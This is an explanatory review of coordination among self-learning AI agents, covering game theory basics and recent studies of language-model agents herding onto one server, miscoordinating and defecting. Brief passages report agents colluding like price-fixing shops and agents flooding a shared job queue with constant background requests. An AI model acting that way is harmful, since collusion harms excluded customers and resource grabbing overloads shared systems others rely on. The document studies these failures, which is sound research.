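# Coordination among self-learning AI systems: how it fails and what game theory offers to repair it

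## What self-learning agents are and what it means for them to coordinate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a warehouse robot, a program that trades on an electronic market, a controller in a power network, or a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that acts through software tools. An agent is self-learning if it changes its behaviour in response to its own experience, either by updating its parameters (the internal numbers that determine what it does) or by storing memories and using them later. Designers use learning because they often cannot specify good behaviour in advance for a complicated environment, and because behaviour that works now may not work after the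 environment changes.

When several such agents act together, each faces a difficulty that a single learner does not, because the effect of its action depends on what the others do at the same moment, and the others are changing too. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) describes coordination as the requirement that the agents' choices be mutually consistent, so that their actions have the intended effect. Agents may need to coordinate even if they don't share a goal. A follow-up chapter, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2010), gives the example of neighbouring countries with connected electricity networks, each managed by one agent. Each agent looks after its own country's energy interests, but they must all settle on compatible flows of power across the borders.

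### How one agent learns

Most of the algorithms in the 2008 survey descend from Q-learning, a method for a single agent. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a state (the situation it is in) and an action. The entry Q(x, u) is its current estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action u in state x and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

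Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [ r + γ max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u) ]

On the right, r is the reward the agent has just received and x′ is the state it has landed in. The term max Q(x′, u′) is the largest table entry for x′ across all available actions u′, and represents the best the agent can expect from there. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. The learning rate α is above 0 and at most 1, and sets how far the entry moves. The square brackets hold the temporal difference, which is the gap between the agent's new estimate, made with one more step of experience, and its previous one.

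Suppose a delivery robot at a junction has an entry of 2 for turning left. It turns left, receives a reward of 1, and arrives at a spot where the best entry is 5. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The gap between the estimate and the old entry is 3.5, so with α = 0.1 the entry rises by 0.35, to 2.35. If the same thing happens again, the entry rises to 2.665, and with enough repetitions it approaches 5.5.

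The table also yields a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest entry. An agent that was greedy from the start might never discover that a neglected action is better, so agents have to explore. One way is to pick a random action with some small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Another, Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the "temperature" τ controls the randomness. With two actions valued at 3 and 2, the agent takes the better one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost always at a temperature of 0.1.

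The entries provably converge to the true optimal values under conditions that Buşoniu and colleagues list. The agent must store a separate value for each state and action, and it must keep trying every action in every state. Its learning rates must shrink at a pace that makes their sum infinite, so that the estimates can move any distance, but keeps the sum of their squares finite, so that random noise averages out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify, but the constant 0.1 in the example does not. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of rewards and next states.

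### Several learners at once

A second robot breaks that assumption. If it also learns to use the left corridor and the two get in each other's way, the first robot's reward for turning left might fall from 1 to −2. The value its entry was climbing towards then falls from 5.5 to 2.5, although the building hasn't changed. An agent's learning problem keeps changing because the other agents are learning too, which is called nonstationarity. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) uses the term independent learner for an agent that ignores this issue and treats the others as part of a fixed environment. Such learners often do acceptably in practice, but outside some special cases they may never settle.

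The standard model for this situation is the stochastic game. It consists of agents, states, a set of available actions for each agent, a rule for how the state changes, and a reward rule for each agent. Both kinds of rule depend on the joint action, the combination of actions that all the agents take at one moment. With a single agent, the model becomes a Markov decision process, the setting for which Q-learning was invented. If there is only one state, it becomes the usual textbook game, a table of payoffs that measure how good each outcome is for each agent.

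In an example from Buşoniu and colleagues, two cleaning robots reach a junction between the left and right wings of a building. The left wing is smaller and takes less time and energy to clean, so it has a higher payoff. If both robots clean the same wing, they waste effort. In each cell, the first number is robot 1's payoff and the second is robot 2's.

| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right |
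|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes left | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Robot 1 goes right | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. If robot 2 goes right, robot 1's best response is to go left, which earns it 3 instead of 0. If robot 2 goes left, robot 1's best response is to go right, which earns it 2 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The two obvious equilibria here are robot 1 going left while robot 2 goes right, and the reverse.

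In a third equilibrium, each robot chooses at random, going left with probability 3/5 and right with probability 2/5. Against a partner that does this, going left earns an average of 3 × 2/5 = 6/5 and going right earns 2 × 3/5 = 6/5, so neither robot can do better by switching. But the robots end up in the same wing 52% of the time, and each earns 1.2 on average, less than the 2 that the worse-off robot gets in either of the other equilibria.

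Every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if policies may be random, and many have several. The definition doesn't cover whether the outcome is good. To compare outcomes, economists use the Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from the random equilibrium to either of the other two is a Pareto improvement because both robots gain, but moving between those two is not, because one robot's payoff drops from 3 to 2. If welfare is the sum of the payoffs, those two equilibria are equally good, with a total of 5 each, so the payoffs are no basis for choosing between them.

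In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) raise the same question for road traffic, asking whether whole populations of drivers could follow joint policies that would be Pareto improvements on the equilibria of uncoordinated driving, and whether a navigation app could bring this about while each driver still had reason to take part. They define cooperation as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare. Cooperation in this sense requires more than coordination. For example, two robots that each expect the other to randomise are consistent with each other but still waste half their trips.

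### Three kinds of task

The survey sorts stochastic games by how the agents' rewards relate. In a fully cooperative game, all agents have the same reward function. In a fully competitive game, which normally has two agents, whatever one agent gains the other loses. All other games are mixed, including the cleaning robot example.

Agents with identical rewards still need to coordinate. In another example from Buşoniu and colleagues, two robots travelling in formation approach an obstacle. If both swerve left or both swerve right, they stay in formation as they pass it, and the shared value is 10. If the robot on the left swerves right and the robot on the right swerves left, they collide, and the value is −10. Both robots can learn all these values perfectly and still crash, because two joint actions are equally good and the values don't determine which one to take. Buşoniu and colleagues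 remark that coordination is typically a matter of breaking such ties consistently.

In full competition, by contrast, neither agent has anything to gain from an understanding with the other. For example, one agent may try to reach a goal while a second tries to catch it. The first can protect itself, whatever its opponent does, by picking the action whose worst case is least bad. Such situations, including chess and Go, have drawn a great deal of research, but they are a small share of the possibilities. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of two-player games with two actions per player, based on how the players rank the four outcomes. It contains 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority involve some common interest. Deployed systems may not divide in the same proportions, because real situations are not a random sample of these games.

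### What the 2008 survey covers

The survey by Buşoniu and colleagues covers only finite sets of states and actions, because nearly all the results of the time did. They report that researchers had applied most of the algorithms only to small problems, such as one-state games and grid-worlds, and that most needed an explicit table of values. Few could work with incomplete or uncertain observations. For real applications, such as traffic signals or teams of robots, engineers tended to prefer fairly direct adaptations of single-agent methods, which came without guarantees. The survey does not discuss artificial general intelligence.

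It names five challenges that bear on any group of learners:

- It is hard to specify a learning goal, because the agents' returns are correlated and the agents cannot all maximise them independently.
- The problem is nonstationary: the best policy for each agent moves as the other agents' policies move.
- The agents need to coordinate, since the effect of each action depends on what the others do.
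- Exploration disturbs others, so an agent that experiments too much can destabilise its neighbours' learning and thereby make its own task harder.
- The table of states and joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

We can only infer how much of this applies to far more capable systems. The definitions of joint action, best response and Nash equilibrium still apply, because they don't depend on how an agent works inside or how clever it is. The convergence results carry over poorly, because they assume that an agent stores a separate value for every state and action, and an agent whose "state" is a long stretch of text will hardly ever meet the same state twice.

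### How language-model agents learn in use

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools over many steps, for instance by running commands in a code repository until the tests pass. Its behaviour is determined by its weights, which are the model's parameters, and its context, which is the text it is given when it acts. Experience can change either one. Updating the weights resembles Q-learning in that both change values stored inside the agent. Adapting through context keeps the weights fixed and changes the text the model reads, which can include notes on earlier attempts, facts it has looked up, or whole transcripts of past work.

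As of 2026, most language-model agents in use learn in the second way, when they learn at all. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) reviewed memory systems in *Position* and found that adaptation happens almost exclusively through external memory and context, while the core model stays frozen. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the frozen weights to the cost and complexity of continual updates, and keeps the agent's experience in a library of skills instead. Given a task, the agent reads a relevant skill, acts on it, and uses the feedback to rewrite the library. Another reason for caution about changing weights is that an update that helps with one task can damage performance on others, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

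Without such a library, an agent may carry nothing over from one job to the next. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes deployed agents as largely static for this reason. By the definition above, an agent that carries nothing over is not self-learning across tasks, even if it is capable within one. Companies have begun to sell features meant to carry learning between jobs. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a product announcement from the developer of the Claude models, introduced a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and tidies its memories to improve later work. In a session for developers, Anthropic (2026) called agents with these features "self-learning systems".

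One exception is Cursor, which makes a coding tool and updates the weights of its Composer model while people are using it. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, and runs a set of tests on the result before release. The cycle takes about five hours, so a better version can go out several times a day.

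In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) measured what each route contributes. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, streams of related tasks in a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database, 109 tasks in total. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. With no adaptation, it succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. Replaying its past attempts in context, along with the feedback on them, raised this to 49.4%. The best combination, which added reinforcement learning on the weights, reached 51.6%.

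So most of this model's improvement came from memory, which counts as learning by any practical standard. With past attempts in view, the agent looked things up less and finished sooner, but it often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its own answer. Adding weight updates helped restore those checks. Mirtaheri and colleagues studied agents working alone, in environments whose structure did not change. In a group, the same habit could do more harm, because an agent that relies on past attempts and checks less may be slow to notice that another agent has changed its behaviour.

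Memory also alters the pace of nonstationarity. A Q-learner shifts its estimates slightly at every step, whereas a new note in an agent's memory can change its behaviour on the next task without any training. Weight updates sent to every copy of a model create a different problem, since many agents may then change in the same way at once. The theory of 2008 did not assume such abrupt or simultaneous changes.

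### Networks of agents and general intelligence

Agents are networked when they can exchange information with one another. Zhang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for one of three ways to organise a group. In the first, a central controller gathers every agent's observations and can even design every agent's policy. In the second, which they call networked, there is no controller, and each agent shares information only with its neighbours over a communication network. In the third, the agents exchange nothing explicitly, and each relies on its own observations. It is easier to prove that learning will converge for networked agents than for agents that exchange nothing, but harder than for a single agent.

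Networks of language-model agents are more loosely organized. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let an agent find and use tools and call on other agents, often across company boundaries and without a fixed set of neighbours. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose AI system able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. It argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents connected by such protocols, whose skills complement one another although no single agent is general.

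Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis report. Agent A takes the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D runs code on the figures to find trends, and agent A writes up the result. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone. This is a convincing example of division of labour, and software of this sort already exists. Such software is still far from a network that can do everything people do, and Tomašev and colleagues present the patchwork as a hypothesis that deserves serious attention rather than as a forecast.

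They support it with two arguments. The first is that individual models have uneven skills. They noted that most models at the end of 2025 could manage software tasks of under three hours. This argument has weakened, since agents in late 2026 often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The second argument is economic and has held up better. A frontier model is an expensive way to do most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper, more specialised agents where these are good enough, and the specialists then need to pass work to one another. This would still be true if a single system became fully general, as long as cheaper specialists remained worth using.

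A patchwork would also be hard to recognise. Developers can test a single system for general ability before they release it, but there may be no clear point at which a network becomes generally capable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks, across a wide range of fields, that none of their members can solve alone. They add that interaction between agents can produce harmful behaviour, including collusion and coordination failures, that is not necessarily predictable from the agents' known individual properties.

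## Identifying which coordination problem the agents have

Two groups of agents can fail in ways that look the same, such as crashing or leaving a machine idle, but need different repairs. A rule about which side to pass on helps robots that only lack a rule, but not agents that each profit from breaking it. The payoffs determine which problem the agents have, and five small games show the main possibilities.

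### Five small games

In the full version of Buşoniu and colleagues' example, the two robots approach an obstacle in formation. Each can go left, straight or right, and both receive the value in the cell for their pair of moves.

| | Robot 2 left | Robot 2 straight | Robot 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 left | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| Robot 1 straight | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Robot 1 right | −10 | −5 | 10 |

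Left-left and right-right are both equilibria, because either robot would lose by switching alone. In a third equilibrium, robot 1 goes left with probability 2/3 and robot 2 with probability 1/3, for an average payoff of only 3.3. If each robot tosses its own fair coin, the average is 2.5. Neither robot has any reason to mislead the other or hold out for something better. They only need a way to break the tie, such as a convention.

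The two cleaning robots also face a tie, but they rank the tied outcomes differently, since whoever gets the left wing earns 3 and the other earns 2. In their random equilibrium, each goes left with probability 3/5 and earns 6/5 on average. Buşoniu and colleagues use this game to illustrate the equilibrium selection problem, the difficulty of getting all agents to play the same equilibrium when there are several. A convention would hold here too once in place, since neither robot gains by breaking it alone, but the robots' owners might disagree about which convention to adopt.

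In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt smaller prey alone. The payoffs below come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017).

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 goes alone | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both going alone. Suppose agent 1 believes that its partner will hunt with probability p. Hunting then earns 4p on average, and going alone earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so hunting is better only if p is above 1/2. An agent that wants the stag may therefore sensibly go alone because it doubts its partner. If the hunt needs all of five agents and the payoffs are otherwise the same, each agent must think it more likely than not that the other four will all turn up. If their choices are independent,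 larger groups require more confidence in each member, and with five agents each of the other four must be about 84% likely to turn up.

Trust is no help in the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect and earn 1 each, although both would earn 2 if they cooperated. Defecting is still the best response when an agent is certain that its partner will cooperate, so each agent would gain by breaking a convention to cooperate. In a single encounter, cooperation requires a change to the payoffs, such as a contract with a penalty for defecting.

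Leibo and colleagues separate two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of also defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, greed is 3 − 2 = 1 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1. The stag hunt has fear but no greed, since an agent that abandons a willing partner drops from 4 to 3. The game of chicken has greed but no fear. All three are social dilemmas, meaning that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection but greed, fear or both give agents a reason to defect.

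The last game is congestion. Two agents each send a job to one of two servers, each of which can process one job. If both jobs arrive at the same server, it processes one at random, so each agent succeeds half the time.

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| Agent 1 picks B | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

Each agent does equally well on any server, as long as the other agent uses a different one. If both choose at random with equal odds, each succeeds 75% of the time.

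### Estimating the payoffs of a real system

A real system doesn't come with a payoff table, but a designer who has a simulator of the system can use it to build one. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys two decades of work on this method, which goes roughly as follows.

1. List a few strategies that the agents might follow. A strategy here is a whole policy, such as "retry at once" or "wait a random time, then retry".
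2. Simulate every combination of these strategies many times, and average what each agent earns.
3. For each combination, work out each agent's regret, which is the most it could gain by switching alone to another strategy on the list. A combination in which nobody has any regret is an equilibrium.
4. Count the equilibria, and compare the welfare in each with the best that any combination achieves.

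Wellman and colleagues illustrate the first three steps with three bidders who compete for three goods sold one after another. Each bidder always bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next good would add to its holdings. The bidders are interchangeable, so the 27 combinations reduce to ten, and they simulated each one 10,000 times. When all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. Switching alone to 0.5 lowers a bidder's earnings to 44.2, and switching alone to 0.7 lowers them to 28.9, so all three bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium.

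When all three bidders bid 0.5, each earns an estimated 36.8, and a bidder that switches alone to 0.3 earns 36.9. These estimates imply that bidding 0.5 is not an equilibrium, but sampling error might explain a gain of only 0.1. Someone counting equilibria should therefore include combinations with very small regret (the most any agent could gain by switching alone), because learning agents may get stuck there too.

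For the five small games, the last step gives the results below, with welfare as the sum of both agents' payoffs.

| Game | Welfare at each equilibrium | Best attainable | What the agents lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 20, 20, 6.7 | 20 | A way to break the tie |
| Cleaning robots | 5, 5, 2.4 | 5 | Agreement on who gives way |
| Stag hunt | 8, 4, 2 | 8 | Confidence in the partner |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 4 | A reason not to defect |
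| Congestion | 2, 2, 1.5 | 2 | A way to act differently |

The first thing to check is whether the best attainable outcome is an equilibrium. It is in four of these games, so agents that reach it have no reason to leave. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains by defecting from mutual cooperation, so better information or communication alone won't keep the agents there.

With ten interchangeable agents and ten strategies, there are 92,378 distinct combinations, usually too many to simulate properly. Checking one suspected equilibrium takes far fewer simulations, because it requires only that combination and the ones a single agent could reach by switching strategies. A harder problem is that "no regret" means only that no agent would gain by switching to another strategy on the list. A capable agent may come up with a strategy that nobody listed, and Wellman and colleagues describe the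 analysis as a loop in which the designer keeps adding strategies and solving again.

The strategies can also come from learning. Leibo and colleagues trained agents in Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. Some settings produced peaceful policies and others aggressive ones. They then paired the trained policies and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two payoff table. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one of them catches it. Depending on the size of that bonus and how near the wolves had to be to earn it, Wolfpack could be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken. Changing a parameter of the environment may therefore change which coordination problem the agents have.

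With language models, the "strategy" can be the choice of model. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) has a payoff table for 13 models, estimated from about 80,100 simulated games. *CoopEval* (2026) has similar tables and compares each pair's payoffs with the underlying game's payoffs at its Nash equilibrium and under full cooperation. Such tables help a company decide which model should act for it, since the best model may depend on what everyone else has deployed.

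### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a widely used classification based on the agents' goals instead of the equilibria. It sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives. When cooperation is desirable, a failure is miscoordination if the objectives are identical and conflict if they differ. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as competing sellers agreeing on high prices.

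The obstacle game is a case of miscoordination, and Hammond and colleagues ran a similar experiment with driving. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different rules for making way for an emergency vehicle. One learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Each rule was good on its own, but together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning.

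Conflict, in the broad sense used here, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. This includes two cleaning robots that both head left, two stag hunters who hunt separately out of caution, and two defectors in a prisoner's dilemma. These failures need different remedies, so choosing one requires the payoff table as well as the knowledge that the failure is a conflict.

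An analyst can't identify collusion from the payoff table alone. Suppose the agents in the prisoner's dilemma are two shops and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The payoffs stay the same, but customers now want the shops to defect. Before comparing welfare, the analyst has to decide whose payoffs to include, because the people harmed may not be players in the game.

### Why copies of one model choose alike

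In standard game theory, the obstacle and congestion games have the same structure of ties, because swapping the names of one agent's actions turns "choose the same" into "choose differently". But the names matter a great deal when the agents are copies of a language model, because copies tend to make the same choice.

Agents that share a model and receive the same text have the same probability of giving each answer. If that probability is close to one for some answer, nearly all of them will give it, without communicating or imitating each other. This helps when the agents need to choose the same answer but hurts when they need to choose different ones.

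*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in two-player games that each pair played once without communicating. Each model knew only that its partner was running the same model. The study scored the worst symmetric equilibrium as 0, the best joint outcome as 1 and the worst joint outcome as −1. Copies tended to do well in games that rewarded matching choices. But in games that rewarded different choices, several of the smaller open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly every type of game, so running the same model doesn't have to prevent coordination. Among the other models, size was a poor predictor of performance.

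In the cleaning robots example, what two copies earn by choosing the same action depends on how the actions are labelled. In a version where the agents have to match, two copies that both pick option A earn 3 and 2, compared with 1.2 each if they randomise independently. They earn nothing in the original version if both go left.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on congestion. In its final-round test, nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish at most eight. All nine agents received the same evidence that A had just recovered from an outage. Four of the five models sent almost every request to A and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent more requests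 to B than to A and finished 4.88 jobs on average. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 0.74, the group would have finished 7.40 jobs on average.

Sending everything to A isn't an equilibrium. If eight agents go to A, the ninth has a 6/9 chance of getting its job done there but is certain to get it done at B. The agents had not been told how many jobs remained, which might explain the mistake, but Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time when given that number.

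To test whether the agents' similarity was the cause, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt with no instruction for using it. All nine agents saw the same number in some groups and different numbers in others, with both conditions using the same set of numbers. With GPT-6.1 Sol, groups that shared a number finished 5.12 jobs on average, and groups with different numbers finished 7.25. A received almost the same number of requests in both conditions (160 and 158 out of 216), so the gain came from differences within each group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also improved, from 5.50 to 7.25. Differences between agents help only if the agents act on them, and Haiku kept choosing A regardless.

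Similarity between agents might also help in a prisoner's dilemma. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy should cooperate, since the copy will probably reason its way to the same choice. Some decision theorists accept this argument, but others reject it because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Most of the models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested scored above the equilibrium in this game. But copies can also defect together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

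Anthropic saw similar convergence in less artificial work. Thirty agents built on one model came online together to make a computer game, and 18 of them named their git branch (a separate line of work in a shared code repository) "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

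The two cases are probably different problems, although Anthropic attributes both to conformity. The branch names are plainly a congestion problem, since any agent would have been just as well off with another name. In the job queue, an agent may get more work through by asking more often, whatever the others do. If so, the queue is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and a more varied group of agents would flood it too. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models this situation with five agents that share one server. Each request for computing power is rational for the agent that makes it, but together the requests overload the server. A designer could tell the two problems apart by simulating one restrained agent among impatient ones, and one impatient agent among restrained ones. If being impatient helps an agent in both simulations, the remedy has to change the incentives.

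It is also unclear how far these cases apply to ordinary use. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be the same model. Its examples have no matched comparison group of people or mixed models, so they can't show how much of the damage occurred because the agents were alike.

### Capability and scarcity

Herding is harmless when there is room for the herd. Ezaki and colleagues worked out the cost when every agent picks server A. With n jobs waiting, h rounds left, and capacities a and b per round, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is

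min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

With nine jobs, one round, and capacities of six and two, the formula gives 8 − 6 = 2. With only six jobs, or with a second round, it gives zero. Haiku's results matched the formula in every setting tested.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) makes the stronger claim that more sophisticated agents overload scarce resources more. In each round of the experiment, seven agents decided whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. Johnson compared five kinds of population, made more sophisticated by adding different models, learning from rewards, and a tendency to form groups. When the resource had room for less than about half the agents, the simplest population caused the fewest overloads. When there was more room, the most sophisticated populations brought overloads close to zero. The threshold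 stayed near half with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give every car the same cheap software, but that with five stations it should invest in diversity and learning.

The experiment shows that choosing at random with well-calibrated odds is hard to beat when space is short. This is a narrower conclusion than the title's, because the results don't show that a less intelligent agent would do better than a more intelligent one. The language models had between 124 and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and "sophistication" meant extra machinery around them, not better reasoning. Agents in the simplest population made independent weighted coin flips, with the probability set to capacity divided by the number of agents. Setting that probability requires knowing both numbers, which the other agents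 didn't.

For larger models, Johnson points to an earlier paper, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026). Four agents shared a resource with room for two. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%, while random choice would have overloaded it in 31.25%. But the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added. In the paper's three-agent games, changing personality alone raised the overload rate from 25% of rounds with cautious agents to 89% with optimistic ones. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the size comparison is not fully controlled. The resource also had room for exactly half the agents, which puts the comparison at Johnson's crossover and not in the scarce range.

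Other evidence is mixed. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents take jobs to earn the energy they need to stay active, cutting the jobs on offer from 12 to 6 per round shortened the average active life of the larger models. The three small models stayed active throughout, and two of them became more efficient in the cooperative setting. In the server experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol had more time to reason than Haiku but crowded onto one server just as completely. Once the agents had different numbers, only the Sol agents spread out. Greater capability didn't create a difference between agents that lacked one, but in this comparison the model that reasoned more made better use of a difference when it was available.

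Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to miscoordinate less, because they communicate better and reason better about others. But they think conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents also become better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks defected more in the game Gathering, because hitting a moving rival with a beam is harder to learn than picking apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, agents with larger networks cooperated more, because hunting together was the difficult skill.

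## Checking whether learning will settle, and on what

A payoff table shows which outcomes are equilibria, but learning agents may never reach one, or may reach the worst of several. A designer therefore also has to examine how each agent's behaviour changes from one step to the next, and which outcome, if any, the group settles on.

### Stability and adaptation

Buşoniu and colleagues found that most proposals for what a learning agent should achieve centre on stability, meaning that the agent's policy eventually stops changing, and adaptation, meaning that the agent maintains or improves its reward as the other agents change their policies. These aims conflict because an agent that adapts to every change in the others never settles on a policy. Buşoniu and colleagues therefore want algorithms to guarantee a minimum of each, and to limit how badly an agent does while it is still learning.

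One combination is convergence and rationality. Convergence requires an agent to settle on a fixed policy when the others use algorithms from a chosen class. Rationality requires it to reach a best response when the others' policies are fixed. If all the agents meet both requirements, they end in a Nash equilibrium, because each one settles on a fixed policy and the others reach a best response to it. An algorithm called AWESOME meets both requirements in repeated games. It plays best responses while the other agents appear stationary, and otherwise switches to an equilibrium that it computed in advance.

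Some researchers replace rationality with a no-regret requirement. Over time, the agent must earn at least as much as any fixed strategy would have earned against the actions the other agents actually took. The requirement applies even if the others never settle, and it protects the agent from exploitation.

A third proposal does not require convergence and sets only minimum rewards. Targeted optimality requires nearly the best possible reward against a chosen class of opponents, and compatibility requires a good reward when the others use the same algorithm. Safety requires that, against anyone else, the agent gets about as much as it could guarantee by itself. In the cleaning-robot game, a robot can guarantee an average reward of 1.2 by going left with probability 2/5, whatever the other robot does. Robots also average 1.2 in the random equilibrium, so those that reach it do no better than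 the safety level.

### Three games under gradient learning

Gradient learning is an easy rule to analyse. Each agent works out how its average payoff would change if it took one of its actions slightly more often, and moves the probability of that action in the direction that pays. If a is the probability and E the average payoff, the rule is

a ← a + δ × (slope of E with respect to a)

where δ is a small step size and a stays between 0 and 1.

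In the prisoner's dilemma, let agent 1 cooperate with probability a and agent 2 with probability b. Agent 1's average payoff is

2ab + 3(1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a + 2b

The slope with respect to a is −1 everywhere, so agent 1 always moves towards defection, and by symmetry so does agent 2. If both start by cooperating 90% of the time, each earns 1.9. With a step size of 0.01, they reach full defection after 90 steps and earn 1 each. Learning is stable here, but it settles on the worst outcome for the pair. As the term 2b shows, each agent's payoff depends more on the other's cooperation than on its own, but the rule follows only the slope with respect to the agent's own cooperation.

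In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. If a and b are the agents' probabilities of heads, the slope of agent 1's expected payoff with respect to a is 4b − 2, and the slope of agent 2's with respect to b is 2 − 4a. If agent 1 favours heads, agent 2 shifts towards tails, agent 1 follows it to tails, agent 2 moves back to heads, and the cycle repeats. With very small steps, the pair (a, b) travels in a circle around the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.01, a lap takes about 157 steps and each lap is about 13% wider than the one before, until a or b reaches 0 or 1.

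In the cleaning-robot game, let a and b be the probabilities that robots 1 and 2 go left. Robot 1 earns 3a + 2b − 5ab on average, so its earnings change with a at a rate of 3 − 5b. The matching slope for robot 2 is 3 − 5a. If both robots start at the same probability and compute these slopes exactly, they always make identical changes. Their shared probability rises when it is below 3/5 and falls when it is above, so they settle on the random equilibrium at 3/5, which is the worst of the game's three equilibria.

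This result holds only if the robots start exactly alike. With a step size of 0.01, the gap between their probabilities grows by 5% per step, so a gap of 0.001 becomes 0.5 in about 127 steps. The robot that started slightly more likely to go left ends up with the left wing. Robots that learn from their own trips would soon differ by chance, but robots that share one set of weights can't separate this way, because every update changes both equally.

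### Learning fast when losing

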